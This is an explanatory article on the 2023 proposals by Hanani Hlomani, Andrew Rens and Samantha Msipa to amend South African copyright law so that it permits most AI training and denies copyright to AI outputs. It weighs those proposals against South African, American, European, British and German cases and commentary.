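# Hanani Hlomani on artificial intelligence and intellectual property law in Africa

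## Who Hanani Hlomani is and the copyright law he wrote about

Hanani Hlomani is a lawyer from Bulawayo, Zimbabwe, who trained in South Africa. He has worked on data regulation, intellectual property and artificial intelligence (AI) as a research fellow at Research ICT Africa, a think tank in Cape Town. In 2023 he and two colleagues there, Andrew Rens and Samantha Msipa, proposed to South African lawmakers that copyright law should explicitly permit most training of AI on copyright works and give no copyright to what an AI model produces. Two short policy briefs made the same proposals to other African countries, but most of the argument concerns South Africa. Nearly all of it is about copyright, with little on patents or other kinds of intellectual property.

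### Training and posts

Hlomani became interested in intellectual property during his first law degree, at the University of Fort Hare, according to *Hanani Hlomani*, the Mandela Rhodes Foundation's profile of him as one of its 2019 scholars. He went on to a master's degree in intellectual property law at the University of Cape Town (UCT). According to his Research ICT Africa profile, he also worked as a research assistant and law reporter, for bodies including the African Legal Information Institute, and as an associate at AfriConsultFirm, where he advised on commercial, entertainment and intellectual property law.

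The UCT Faculty of Law lists his doctoral thesis, "Unlocking Data for Development in South Africa: Legal Approaches to Equity, Access, and Innovation", as completed in 2026 and supervised or co-supervised by Caroline Ncube, a professor of intellectual property law. Tech Policy Press' contributor's note, *Hanani Hlomani*, describes his projects at the think tank as general data regulation and "information disorders", a term for misinformation and related problems. Copyright and AI are therefore one part of a career that has dealt more with who may use data, and on what terms. Both the think tank's profile and the contributor's note still describe him as a doctoral candidate, so they are out of date on at least that point, and his post since the doctorate is uncertain.

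### The five texts

His five known texts on AI and copyright are all co-written. The most detailed is *Written submissions on aspects of the Copyright Amendment Bill* (2023), in which Rens, Msipa and Hlomani commented on a national bill to amend South Africa's Copyright Act of 1978. They sent it to the Western Cape Provincial Parliament, whose committee on finance, economic opportunities and tourism had invited submissions. The provincial committee had a say because the Bill was then before the National Council of Provinces, the house of the national Parliament that represents the provinces. The three had already sent a similar text to a committee of the Council, and used the provincial hearing to elaborate on some of its points. Canada's International Development Research Centre funded the research through a grant to develop AI policy capacity in Africa.

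Rens and Hlomani make the same case to lawmakers in a set of thirteen slides. The slides are undated but mention Microsoft's January 2023 investment in OpenAI, so they date from that month or later. Rens and Hlomani warn that without clear permission for AI "there will be no Silicon Cape", which suggests that they had the Western Cape committee in mind.

Of the two policy briefs, also from 2023, one covers the training of AI and the other its output. Rens, Hlomani and Msipa (2023), in *Clarifying copyright to enable AI research in Africa*, urged African countries to authorise AI training in their copyright laws. They worried that legal uncertainty would hold back African developers while models from the Global North continued to leave Africa out of both their training data and their results. Rens, Msipa and Hlomani (2023), in *Generative AI and sustainable creativity*, argued that the text,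 images and software AI models produce should have no copyright. They saw this output as a threat to the livelihoods of creative people in Africa.

Hlomani and Rens wrote an opinion article for the general public, *Artificial intelligence, copyright infringement and protection*, which the South African news site Daily Maverick published. Its exact date is uncertain, but it discusses ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and they wrote it while Parliament was still debating the Bill.

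Readers cannot tell Hlomani's own views from his co-authors' in any of these works. According to a note in the submission, all three drafted it, and other staff at the think tank contributed to it and revised it. Rens is listed first on the submission, the slides and both briefs, and Hlomani is listed first in the biographical note under the newspaper article, but the order of names is poor evidence of who thought of what.

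Hlomani is the sole author of "De-regulate and re-regulate: Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa", the fourth chapter of LexisNexis' *Artificial Intelligence and the Law in Africa*. Chijioke Okorie wrote the book's chapter on intellectual property. Hlomani appears to have published nothing on AI and copyright by himself, and nothing further on it with others since 2023. Rens returned to the subject in *Intellectual property policy for Just AI in Africa* (2025), but he wrote that paper alone, so it is no guide to what Hlomani thinks.

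### Copyright, and the ways around it

Copyright is a set of exclusive rights over a work such as a novel, a photograph, a song or a computer program. Only the owner, or somebody with the owner's permission, may do certain things with the work, such as copying it or adapting it (translating a book, for example). Anyone who does so without permission infringes the copyright, and the owner can sue.

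*Whose work is it anyway?* (Singh, 2025) explains that South African copyright protects a work only if it is original, exists in a material form and has a "qualified person" as its author. Copyright also covers only how something is expressed, so anyone may use the facts and ideas in a work. Rens and colleagues give the example of weather data. Training a model to forecast rain from past measurements raises no copyright problem, because nobody owns the measurements, but most of the novels, photographs and program code used to train other models have owners.

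This distinction weakens an example the authors use in the slides, the submission and the article. They cite the prediction of protein structures, which speeds up medical research, as a benefit of AI, and in the article they add that a ban on training with copyright works might stop it. But these predictions rely largely on scientific measurements, which are closer to weather data than to novels. A tool that reads published medical literature would have been a better example, because journal articles are copyright works.

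The law allows some uses of a copyrighted work without permission. These exceptions come in two main designs. South Africa currently uses fair dealing. Its 1978 Act lists purposes, such as private study, and an unlicensed use is lawful only if it serves one of them and is also fair. The alternative is fair use, best known from the United States, under which a court weighs several factors and may find a use fair even if legislators never anticipated it. Okorie, in *The fair dealing/fair use landscape for artificial intelligence innovation and computational research*, compares the two for scientists who want to analyse material held by public bodies such as broadcasters, and whom the choice directly affects.

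When a new technology brings a use that fits none of the listed purposes, that use is unlawful under fair dealing, however little it harms the owner. Under fair use, the person who made the copies can at least argue that the copying was fair, but cannot be sure of winning until a court rules. Lawmakers who choose fair use therefore give up some predictability so that the law can cover uses they did not foresee.

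Training an AI model is a use of this new kind. Rens and colleagues write that it is unclear whether training infringes copyright under the 1978 Act. The question was still open two years later, when Mareka (2025) examined it in a journal article on South Africa and Botswana. Copyright owners have similar rights in both countries, but only South Africa was poised to adopt fair use.

That change was to come through the Copyright Amendment Bill, introduced in 2017, whose section 12A would bring fair use into South African law. Rens and colleagues write that when the Bill came to Parliament, nobody knew the law would need a provision on training AI, and AI could not yet produce text and images that closely resembled human work. By 2023 it could, and the Bill had still not become law. In the Daily Maverick article, Hlomani and Rens called the delays regrettable but saw an opportunity in them.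 Because Parliament was already amending the Copyright Act, Hlomani and Rens needed only to add some words to a text under debate. Their draft clauses are therefore short, in some places a single word.

### How a model comes into being

The systems at issue are products of machine learning, which means they learn a task from examples rather than from rules written by engineers. Engineers run a great many examples through an artificial neural network, a set of simple calculating units arranged in layers, and adjust it repeatedly until it performs the task well. A large language model such as ChatGPT learns from text in this way. Given a prompt, it predicts the next word, then the one after that, until it has produced an answer.

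Training of this sort is one way that computers analyse works in bulk. Another is text and data mining, the search for patterns in large collections. The submission calls all such techniques "informational analysis", and the slides call them "computational analysis".

Copyright law has rules for copying and adapting but none for "training" as such, so a lawyer has to break the process into steps and look for those acts. Rens and Hlomani divide it into six stages on a single slide and give each a legal label. The corpus is the collection of works from which the model will learn.

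| Stage | What happens | Label given by Rens and Hlomani |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling the corpus | Developers gather texts, images or code | Reproduction or temporary copy? |
| Technical pre-processing | They convert the files into a form that the software can use | Reproduction |
| Annotation | People or programs add labels, such as what a picture shows | Adaptation or derivative work? |
| Redaction | Developers delete copies | Delete reproduction |
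| Training | The network learns from the corpus | New software work? |
| Static model | The finished model is ready for use | New software work? |

Four of the six labels end in a question mark. Only pre-processing counts without qualification as reproduction, the legal term for copying, because a developer who turns a web page into plain text or shrinks a photograph to a standard size makes another copy of it.

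Compiling the corpus also looks like copying, since a developer who downloads a million pictures ends up with a million copies. But some copyright laws excuse temporary copies that a machine makes as part of a technical process, and a developer might argue that such an exception covers the corpus. That argument is stronger for a file that the software reads and immediately discards than for a collection that stays on a server for months.

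Annotation raises a different doubt, which is whether labelling a work counts as adapting it. An adaptation is a reworking, roughly what American law calls a "derivative work". Someone who writes "dog, grass, daylight" beside a photograph adds information about it without obviously reworking it. This doubt is absent from the submission, where Rens and colleagues state that machine learning often requires "the reproduction and adaptation of vast numbers of copyright works". They add that a person who labels images does so to prepare them for a machine, and does not use them as a viewer or a student would. That bears on whether the use is excusable, but does not settle whether it is an adaptation. Deleting the copies ends their storage but does not change the fact that somebody made them.

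At the last two stages, the labels instead concern whether the developers have made new software that they can own. The slides leave this open, but the authors are firmer elsewhere. In the Daily Maverick article, they argue that the makers of ChatGPT did not write the code that came out of the training, since the system developed it under their guidance, and that code without a human author has no copyright. In the submission, they reach a similar conclusion on the grounds that an algorithm is mathematics, which copyright has historically excluded. To remove any doubt, they asked Parliament to add algorithms to the Bill's list of things that copyright does not cover, alongside ideas, procedures and mathematical concepts. They also wanted to prevent companies from using exclusive rights over their algorithms to obstruct public authorities that may need to inspect AI systems for bias.

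A finished model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training material almost word for word, and a copyright owner might then argue that the model itself contains a copy of the work. If a court agreed, deleting the corpus would not remove every copy, and each transfer of the model to a new user might create another. The table omits this possible infringement because Rens and Hlomani label the static model only as something that might have copyright.

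### Three questions

From this account Rens and Hlomani draw three questions, and answer each in a line or two.

1. Does training infringe copyright in the individual works in the corpus? Maybe, they reply, but the law should clearly permit most of it.
2. Do AI outputs infringe copyright in those works? "Very very rarely", and existing law can deal with the cases that arise.
3. Do AI outputs themselves have copyright? Probably not, but the law should make this certain.

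Training a model may therefore be lawful even if the model later produces an unlawful copy. A developer may also infringe copyright while assembling the corpus, even if none of the model's outputs resembles a work in it. Who owns an output is a separate question, because a text can contain no copied material and still have no legally recognised author.

The answer on infringing outputs is the least secure of the three. Rens and Hlomani offer no figures for "very very rarely", and they are more cautious in the Daily Maverick article, where they write that an output may infringe if it incorporates enough of its source. They also write that an artist would find it hard to do anything about it, because products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's programming assistant Copilot omit credits to their sources by design, and a lawsuit across borders is slow and expensive. A small number of proven cases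 could reflect the difficulty of proof as much as the rarity of copying. The submission mentions the matter only in a footnote on *Andersen v. Stability AI*, an American case in which artists sued the maker of an image generator, and comments that existing law can resolve such disputes. It proposes no clause on infringing outputs, but its amendments on training and on the ownership of outputs answer the other two questions.

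Like Rens and Hlomani, Mareka considers the protection of outputs and the legality of training. Instead of asking about infringing outputs, he asks whether the owners of works used in training should be compensated. Rens and Hlomani's three questions don't cover payment, which a country could require from developers as a condition of permitting training.

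## Permission to train AI on copyright works

The argument for permitting training starts from the number of works involved. Rens and colleagues write that a researcher could not in practice trace the owners of even a thousand images and get consent from them all, and many training sets contain hundreds of thousands or millions of items. A developer who needed every owner's consent could not train a model on a set that large.

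Some companies avoid the problem because they already hold large libraries. In *Copyright Policy Considerations for Botswana and South Africa*, Mareka gives the example of Adobe, which trained its Firefly image generator on its own stock pictures and on works out of copyright. He accepts that start-ups can rarely do the same.

African researchers have struggled to get permission even when they had only one owner to ask. Okorie describes a research group at the University of Pretoria that spent several years asking the South African Broadcasting Corporation (SABC) for permission to build language tools from its news. In 2023 the SABC said it would grant a free licence only if it kept the rights to its content, to translations made with the tools and to any annotated datasets with commercial potential. A former board member pointed out that the SABC drew about 80% of its revenue from commercial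 sources and 3% from the state, and suggested that its staff feared giving away something that might later earn money.

The Masakhane community of African language researchers used a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses publications to build 45 models that translate from English into 32 African languages. The researchers had to stop using the collection after the religious organisation refused them a licence. In both cases the owner was easy to find, and the obstacle was its terms or its refusal. These cases support an exception better than the submission's example of a thousand untraceable owners.

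Rens and colleagues also argue, without citing evidence, that legal doubt affects developers unequally, because small researchers and entrepreneurs tend to avoid the risk of a lawsuit while large technology companies accept it. Commentators do disagree about the law. The law firm Bowmans, in *South Africa* (2025), concludes that training on copyright works would likely infringe under the 1978 Act. Miggels, in *The Implementation of the Fair Use Exception into South African Copyright Law*, thinks fair dealing may cover a system built for research. Mareka thinks even training for non-commercial scientific purposes infringes.

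In the slides, Rens and Hlomani write that large companies already hold "millions of our images and texts" that they can use under their terms and conditions. According to Mareka, Meta trained its image generator Emu on pictures that people had shared publicly on its platforms, and X trained its Grok model on its users' posts. Universities have no comparable collection. Rens and colleagues conclude in their first brief that African countries need to build their own capacity, since models from the Global North already leave Africa out.

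Finally, Hlomani and Rens argue in the Daily Maverick article that a blanket ban on training with copyright works might violate section 16(1)(d) of South Africa's Bill of Rights, which protects freedom of scientific research. The argument works well against a total ban, but a freedom to do research does not obviously include a right to copy other people's work. Copyright owners also have a constitutional right. The retired copyright lawyer André Myburgh (2026) reports in *Amendment of the amendment of the Copyright Amendment Bill?* that the Constitutional Court has recognised copyright as property that the Constitution protects against arbitrary deprivation.

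The argument for a copyright exception rests on a claim about access to knowledge. A person can take facts and ideas from a book by reading it, but a computer must copy the book first, and copying needs permission. The copyright owner can therefore block a computer's access to information that nobody owns, such as how isiZulu forms its verbs. An exception would let researchers learn from works in bulk without letting them republish those works. The comparison with reading is more convincing for a tool that translates or classifies than for a model that writes stories or draws pictures, which can compete with the people whose work it learned from.

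### Three words in section 12A

Rens and colleagues believed that section 12A already allowed training if the use was fair, but they wanted Parliament to remove any doubt. They asked it to add informational analysis to the permitted purpose of research, so that the item would read "Research, including informational analysis, private study or personal use".

The insertion would have helped because courts may read "research" broadly or narrowly, as the University of Cape Town's *The proposed fair use exception under South Africa's Copyright Amendment Bill* (2019) points out. A narrow reading might cover a university laboratory but exclude a company that builds a chatbot. Still, the insertion would not have settled the matter, since a court could decide that only analysis done as research qualifies. Rens and colleagues did not propose a definition of informational analysis. Developers could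 also argue for fair use without the insertion, because the list of purposes is open-ended.

A permitted purpose is only the start, because the use must also be fair. In the version of the Bill that the submission cites, the Parliament of South Africa requires courts to consider all relevant factors, including:

- the nature of the work;
- how much of the work the person used, and how substantial that part is in relation to the whole;
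- the purpose and character of the use, including whether its purpose differs from the work's own, and whether it is commercial or for non-profit research, library or educational purposes;
- the "substitution effect" of the use on the potential market for the work.

The user must also name the source and the author. Myburgh notes that American fair use has no such requirement, and that the South African one applies if the names appear on the work. Rens and colleagues don't discuss the requirement, although it could be a serious obstacle for anyone who trains a model on millions of web pages. A developer might publish a list of sources alongside the model, but it's unclear whether that would be enough.

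The Bill has a separate exception for transient copies made as part of a technical process, but developers would not easily avoid the test by relying on it. In its *Proposed amendments for advertising* (2021), the Portfolio Committee on Trade and Industry kept the fairness factors unchanged and proposed to apply them to that exception too.

### A translation model and an imitation model

A university might train a translation model on many isiZulu news articles, and a company might train an image generator on one artist's pictures to imitate her style. Rens and colleagues use the second example to show that section 12A has limits.

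| Factor | Translation model | Imitation model |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the work | Published and largely factual | Highly creative |
| Amount used | Whole articles | Whole pictures, perhaps all she has made |
| Purpose | Different from that of the articles, and non-profit | Much the same as that of her pictures, and commercial |
| Substitution | Slight, since nobody uses a translation tool to get the news | Customers may buy the imitation instead |
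| Naming the author | Possible, if the university keeps the bylines | Easy |

Training the translation model would probably be fair use because, although the university copies whole articles, nobody reads the copies. It is less clear whether lost licence fees count as harm to the market. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that people who requested the SABC's language data were told that they had to license it first, because models trained on it could be commercialised. The SABC loses little apart from such fees, but counting them would mean that nearly all training without a licence fee harms a market. In June 2025 two federal judges in California refused to count them, because an owner is entitled to a fee for training only if the training is not fair use.

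Rens and colleagues state flatly that section 12A would not permit the imitation model, relying on a 2022 opinion from Israel's Ministry of Justice. They are probably right, but the company could argue that section 12A lists "tribute, homage or pastiche" among its purposes. Miggels quotes a European scholarly opinion that pastiche means more than the mere imitation of a style, which would help the artist. The company could also argue that copyright does not protect style, and that the market factor concerns the market for "the work in question". The artist may lose a commission to a new picture in her style without that picture replacing any she has already made.

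General-purpose image generators are a harder case because developers train them on the work of many artists, but they can still imitate a single artist on request. The submission's example covers a model trained only on one artist's pictures, and Hlomani and Rens exclude an AI "trained to imitate the style of an artist". The developer of a general model could reply that imitation was never the purpose, but the artist would still lose the same commission.

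### Who would benefit

Keyan Tomaselli, a humanities professor at the University of Johannesburg, opposes the exception because he expects foreign companies to benefit most from it. In the Mail & Guardian article *Copyright Bill feeds into Big Tech’s agenda to grab creative content* (2024), he argues that section 12A would give large technology companies a "safe haven" for machine learning without consent or payment. He distinguishes such training from Google Books, the book-search service that an American court accepted as fair use. He says Google credited authors and publishers and made only small sections of their books searchable, whereas training serves only to make the developer's product more valuable. He adds that American lawyers have been asking when the Bill will become law because their clients are thinking of moving their training to South Africa.

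Tomaselli names none of these lawyers, and he only speculates when he links section 12A to a workshop that Google co-hosted before 2017. But companies have a reason to care where they train AI, because the copyright law that applies is usually that of the country where the copying happens. In the British case *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the picture agency Getty dropped its training claim because it could not show that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom.

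Rens and Hlomani had already answered part of the objection in their slides, where they write that "Big tech companies don't need a copyright exception" because they have their users' material. Litigation in the United States has undermined this reply. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, downloaded millions of books from pirate sites and bought and scanned printed ones. When authors sued, it relied on fair use. Meta also relied on fair use, although it has the material people post on its platforms. Large companies want books too, and they need a legal basis for copying them.

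The more convincing reply, in the Daily Maverick article, is that restrictions in South Africa would not stop AI development elsewhere and would only hold the country back. A company that trains its models in California gains little from a South African exception unless it moves, but a researcher in Pretoria has no other law to rely on.

Even so, an exception open to everyone does not clearly favour local developers. Google could copy the same isiZulu articles as the university, and it has far more computing power. Section 12A favours non-profit research, which would help the university, but a start-up in Cape Town would have to defend its commercial purpose just as Google would. An exception is also only a defence against a claim of infringement, so it would not oblige the SABC to hand over its archive. Non-profit researchers who work with material already online would therefore benefit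 most clearly.

Denise Nicholson, a copyright consultant, also defends fair use on its record. In *Copyright law must be flexible* (Mail & Guardian, 2024), she wrote that it has benefited the United States and at least twelve other countries, and that warnings of catastrophic damage to creative industries are misleading. But she does not discuss AI, and most of that record predates models that can produce competing works.

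### Paying artists

Mareka would accept training but make developers pay for it. He argues that creative work in southern Africa is already insecure, and that commercial models trained on artists' work threaten to flood their market. He says that under present law artists can claim damages from developers who have used their work without permission, and that a South African court may base those damages on a reasonable royalty. He would allow non-commercial research, because it may not harm the artists' market.

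Mareka looks to collecting societies to collect the money. These bodies license works and distribute royalties for their members, and they would use metadata and watermarks to trace members' works in training data. He also discusses a levy on developers' annual revenue, proposed by the legal scholars Frank Pasquale and Haochen Sun, and suggests that Botswana and South Africa could vary the rate according to a company's turnover.

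He acknowledges that the societies in both countries lack the technical means to detect such use, and that Botswana's may still keep up to 30% of what it collects for administration. He also notes that a levy on foreign developers would depend on action by those developers' governments.

Rens, Msipa and Hlomani do not directly reply to the demand for payment. Hlomani and Rens concede that artists' collective work goes into systems that make competing products easy to produce, but their main protection for artists is to deny copyright to AI outputs, which would bring artists no income from training. Their argument that owners are impossible to trace is a reason not to require individual permission before training, but it does not rebut Mareka's demand. Under a levy, training could go ahead and payments could be settled afterwards, so the two proposals are compatible. Miggels, who supports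 fair use and cites their first brief, wants training encouraged where there are safeguards and a system of remuneration.

### The American, European and British comparison

Rens and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was "widespread agreement" that American fair use covers most machine learning. Their source was a 2020 United States Patent and Trademark Office report on public views, published before the lawsuits over generative AI. According to the slides, the United States also leads the world in AI. But the country has unusual amounts of capital and computing power, so its lead is weak evidence of the effect of copyright law.

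Courts have since been more divided. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided in June 2025, a California judge held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that fair use did not excuse Anthropic's pirated copies. According to Bowmans, the judge compared the authors' fear of competing works to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge in the same court took that fear seriously, reasoning that large numbers of machine-made books could replace human ones in the market and that training without permission would therefore be unlawful in many cases. Meta still won because the authors had not produced enough evidence of such harm. Mareka cites the judge's reasoning but does not mention this outcome.

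*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic later settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, with final approval in July 2026. It also reports that in September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that ROSS Intelligence had no fair use defence for training a legal search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, a rival service. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so it is still unsettled whether fair use covers training generative AI on copyright works.

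These rulings support the submission's claim that fair use is flexible enough to stop exploitative copying. They give less support to its promise of certainty for small developers, because courts apply the test only after the copying is done. Anthropic and Meta could afford years of litigation over whether their copying was fair, but the test is much less useful to a researcher who avoids legal risk.

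South African courts might also reach different results, although Mareka says that section 12A has the same factors as American law and Bowmans calls the two largely aligned. American courts consider the effect on the "value" of a work as well as on its market, and Myburgh points out that section 12A leaves value out. An American expert told the Constitutional Court that the omission would widen the exception, though the Court read the substitution factor as a limit. If many cheap imitations lower the price of an artist's pictures, her lawyers would have to present the loss as substitution.

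The submission cites one scholar, Christophe Geiger, writing in 2021, for its claim that the European Union's exception is unworkable. The EU in fact has two exceptions, both in its 2019 copyright directive. Article 3 allows universities and other research organisations to mine works they have lawful access to, and owners cannot opt out. Article 4 extends this permission to everyone, including companies, unless the owner has reserved the right. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations.

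The slides describe both the European and the British rules as "narrow", but the word fits the British rules better. The British exception covers only non-commercial research by people with lawful access to the work. In December 2024 the government proposed to also let companies train AI on copyright works unless the owners opted out. Creative industries strongly opposed the plan.

Either the British or the EU rules would serve the university in the isiZulu example well. If it could lawfully read the articles online, it could copy them for analysis without arguing about the four fair use factors. However, it could not freely publish the collected articles for others to use, and the Pretoria group did want to share its data. A South African start-up would do worse, because the British exception would not cover it and any publisher could opt out of the EU one. Rens and colleagues therefore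 had good reason to prefer section 12A for commercial developers, but the exceptions they dismissed offer more certainty for the academic research they also wanted to protect.

### Memorised text

The clearest test of Rens and Hlomani's claim that outputs infringe "very very rarely" is a German case, *GEMA v OpenAI*. GEMA, a collecting society for music, sued over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that the outputs infringed copyright and that OpenAI, rather than its users, was responsible. It also held that the lyrics memorised in the model were unlawful copies. The exception for text and data mining did not protect OpenAI, because it covers copying for analysis and the model had retained the lyrics themselves.

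A week earlier, by contrast, the High Court in London had held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures used to train it. Whether a model contains copies may therefore depend on the model, the evidence of what it can reproduce, and the country.

No court has measured how often outputs infringe. Infringements of nine songs are consistent with a very low rate across all of ChatGPT's answers, but a low overall rate matters little to the owner of a famous lyric that the model can reproduce on request. The American rulings do not settle the question either, because the plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not allege that Claude's outputs infringed their copyright.

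The second half of the claim, that existing law can deal with such cases, has held up better. The Munich court found against OpenAI without a special law on AI outputs, but the claimant was a large collecting society with resources that few individual artists have. The ruling also makes it harder to treat training and outputs as separate questions, as the slides do. If a model contains copies of the works it was trained on, permission to train it may not include permission to distribute it. The wording that Rens and colleagues proposed for section 12A does not address those copies.

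## Whether AI outputs should have copyright

Rens and Hlomani think AI outputs probably have no copyright under present law, and they want Parliament to confirm this in law. Their first reason is that copyright exists to encourage people to create. Rens and colleagues argue that even when a company owns the copyright in a work, it does so because a person made the work as its employee or on commission. A model needs no encouragement, and they think its developer needs none either. Developers charge heavier users, and their models have already produced millions of outputs without any clear promise of copyright. In the slides, Rens and Hlomani add that Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and another $10 billion in January 2023.

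British evidence supports them on this point. Since 1988 the United Kingdom has given copyright to computer-generated works that have no human author. According to the UK Government's *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence*, published in March 2026, OpenAI said it would lose nothing if this protection ended, because it does not claim copyright in outputs. The United States and China have no such rule, and both attract more investment in AI than the UK.

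Rens and colleagues also warn that Parliament could hardly take the right back after granting it, because the new owners would resist. Britain's experience is mixed. The government now proposes to abolish its rule, and 78% of the people who answered that part of its online survey opposed keeping it. But in the summer of 2026, *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*, a note by the law firm RPC, still described removal only as likely. The government also found little sign that anyone uses the right, and a right that publishers and studios relied on every day would have more defenders.

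### Competition with artists

The last reason is that models work much faster and on a much larger scale than people, so copyright in their outputs would create "very unequal competition" with human creators. In the Daily Maverick article, Hlomani and Rens conclude that refusing copyright would reduce the incentive to generate replacements for artists' work. But they also write that copyright is unlikely to motivate AI developers. If so, refusing it would not make developers produce less.

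The argument applies better to the developers' customers. If any rival could film a machine-written script without paying, a film studio might keep its scriptwriters, or hire someone to rewrite the script so that at least the changes had copyright. But a shop that needs a picture for a leaflet rarely cares whether others copy it. Without copyright, the next shop can even use the picture for free instead of paying an illustrator or a picture library.

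Refusing copyright to AI outputs would help novelists, songwriters and scriptwriters, whose work sells because nobody else may copy it, more than illustrators and copywriters, whose clients often use a piece once. It would not reduce the number of AI outputs that already compete with them. Many respondents to the British consultation expected human creators to gain if this copyright were abolished, but the government found that their figures were often speculative.

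### Originality and the Moneyweb case

Hlomani and Rens also argue in the article that AI outputs fail South Africa's test of originality. They call the test "sweat of the brow" and say it considers effort, skill and creativity. They cite a dispute between two publishers of financial news to support their claim that a work must also be creative and not a slavish copy.

The article is wrong about creativity. In *Moneyweb (Pty) Limited v Media 24 Limited*, Acting Judge Berger held that "creativity is not required to make a work original". The author must not have copied the work, and must have put more than trivial skill, judgment or labour into it. Berger also called "sweat of the brow" an imprecise expression. Time and effort count, but a court must weigh everything relevant and make a value judgment. The article is right that a slavish copy does not qualify.

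The paper's related argument, that outputs can hardly be original because they derive from existing texts, is also too broad. Berger accepted that a work can be original even if its author used existing material. Under section 2(3) of South Africa's *Copyright Act 98 of 1978*, a work can have copyright even if making it infringed the copyright in another work.

Although these mistakes make the article's account of present law less reliable, they strengthen the case for amending it. Someone who spent forty hours refining prompts for a picture could argue in a South African court that the labour was more than trivial. The court might answer that the picture did not come from that person's own skill or labour, because the model had determined most of its details. Singh notes that no South African court has yet ruled on this.

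### The proposed section 2A(3)

Rens and colleagues wanted Parliament to settle the matter with a new subsection in three paragraphs:

- **(a)** Copyright covers only what results from "a natural person's skill, effort and creativity".
- **(b)** In a dispute, the author or the author's successor must prove that a work, or the disputed aspect of it, meets this standard.
- **(c)** Prompting an automated system, or selecting, filtering and sequencing its products, is not enough to meet it.

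A natural person is a human being, not a juristic person such as a company. Paragraph (a) would therefore require a human author, but it would also require creativity in every work, including those made without AI. The 1978 Act protects tables and compilations as literary works, whatever their literary quality, as well as broadcasts and the signals that carry programmes to satellites. A court would have to decide whose creativity had gone into a railway timetable or a satellite signal. The authors do not mention this effect and may not have intended it, since they seem to have believed that the law already required creativity.

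Paragraph (b) is closer to existing law. In the High Court of South Africa's *Moneyweb (Pty) Ltd v Media 24 Ltd and another* (2016), the claimant accepted that it had to prove originality, and it succeeded for only three of its seven articles. One of the articles that failed was a report on politicians' salaries by a freelance journalist, Kim Cloete. She had attended the press conference, taken notes and asked questions, but Berger could not tell how much of the article was her own work and how much repeated what officials had said or handed out. Under paragraph (b), an illustrator accused of using AI might need to have kept sketches and drafts to avoid the same result, so the burden would fall on the people the clause is supposed to protect. The paragraph would also let a court examine one aspect of a work, whereas Berger assessed the originality of each work as a whole.

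Paragraph (c) fits poorly with the authors' own advice on drafting. It lists processes that do not earn copyright, and in the slides they call such a list a "trap" because new technology soon makes it outdated. They also warned Parliament against defining AI. They do not define "automated system" either, so a court might apply the term to a drum machine, or to a camera that takes pictures when an animal passes. A musician who arranges the machine's rhythms and a photographer who picks one frame from thousands could then both have difficulty claiming copyright.

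The authors accepted this risk because they feared that judges would first protect outputs with some human authorship, then outputs with less, until the human part was insignificant. Paragraph (c) would stop that process at the start. It does not mention editing, but in the newspaper article Hlomani and Rens say that someone who significantly edits an output may have copyright in those edits.

### "Natural" in the definition of author

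The authors also asked Parliament to insert "natural" before "person" in six paragraphs of the Act's definition of author. The change would make little difference for novels, paintings and photographs, because the Act already defines their author as the person who makes the work or composes the picture.

Adding "natural" to the definition would matter more for sound recordings and films, whose author is the person who made the arrangements for them, and for computer programs, whose author is the person who controlled their making. That person can currently be a company, so the submission's claim that a company owns copyright only through a human creator is not quite true of South African law. With the change, an individual producer or lead programmer would be the author, and the company would have to get its rights from that individual through employment, a commission or a contract. The submission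 does not discuss the consequences for record labels, film studios and software firms.

The most important of the six is paragraph (h), which Parliament added in 1992. It defines the author of a computer-generated work as the person who undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". The South African law firm Werksmans reads it as allowing AI-generated content to qualify for copyright if a human directed the process. This weakens Rens and Hlomani's answer of "probably not". They do not explain how paragraph (h) fits with their view that copyright has historically covered only human activity.

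If "natural" were inserted, paragraph (h) would exclude only companies and machines from authorship. A human who typed a prompt could still qualify as the author, as a natural person who had made the arrangements. Section 2A(3) would therefore have to refuse copyright to a work even though paragraph (h) gave it an author. A judge could probably reconcile the two provisions by holding that paragraph (h) identifies the author only after a work has met the new test, but deleting the paragraph would have been simpler.

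### American and British law

The submission's main foreign authority is the U.S. Copyright Office's 2022 refusal to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture made by a system called the Creativity Machine. Its developer, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler, had named the machine as sole author and himself as owner. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), holding that the American copyright statute requires a human author. The court reasoned that the statute ties copyright's duration to the author's lifetime, provides for widows and children, and requires signatures for transfers, none of which makes sense for a machine. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

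The decision is narrow. The appeals court did not consider Thaler's argument that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, since he raised it too late. A blog post, Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, predicts that the ruling will have little practical effect, since most people who use AI can avoid Thaler's difficulty by naming themselves as the author. The ruling is also a weak guide to South Africa, because the Act there contains paragraph (h), even though it likewise ties some copyrights to the author's lifetime.

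The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that an AI output can have copyright only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements (*Inside the Copyright Office’s Report, Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, 2025). Prompts alone are not enough, but a person may have copyright in creative changes to outputs or in a creative arrangement of them. The Office illustrated the point about prompts with a picture of a cat. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the prompts had not specified the cat's breed, pose or expression, or the human hand that appeared in the picture.

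The Office bases its view of prompts on "current generally available technology", a phrase IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) quotes from the report. The Office could change its view if later tools let a user control every line of a picture through prompts. South African courts could not make a similar change under paragraph (c) unless Parliament amended it.

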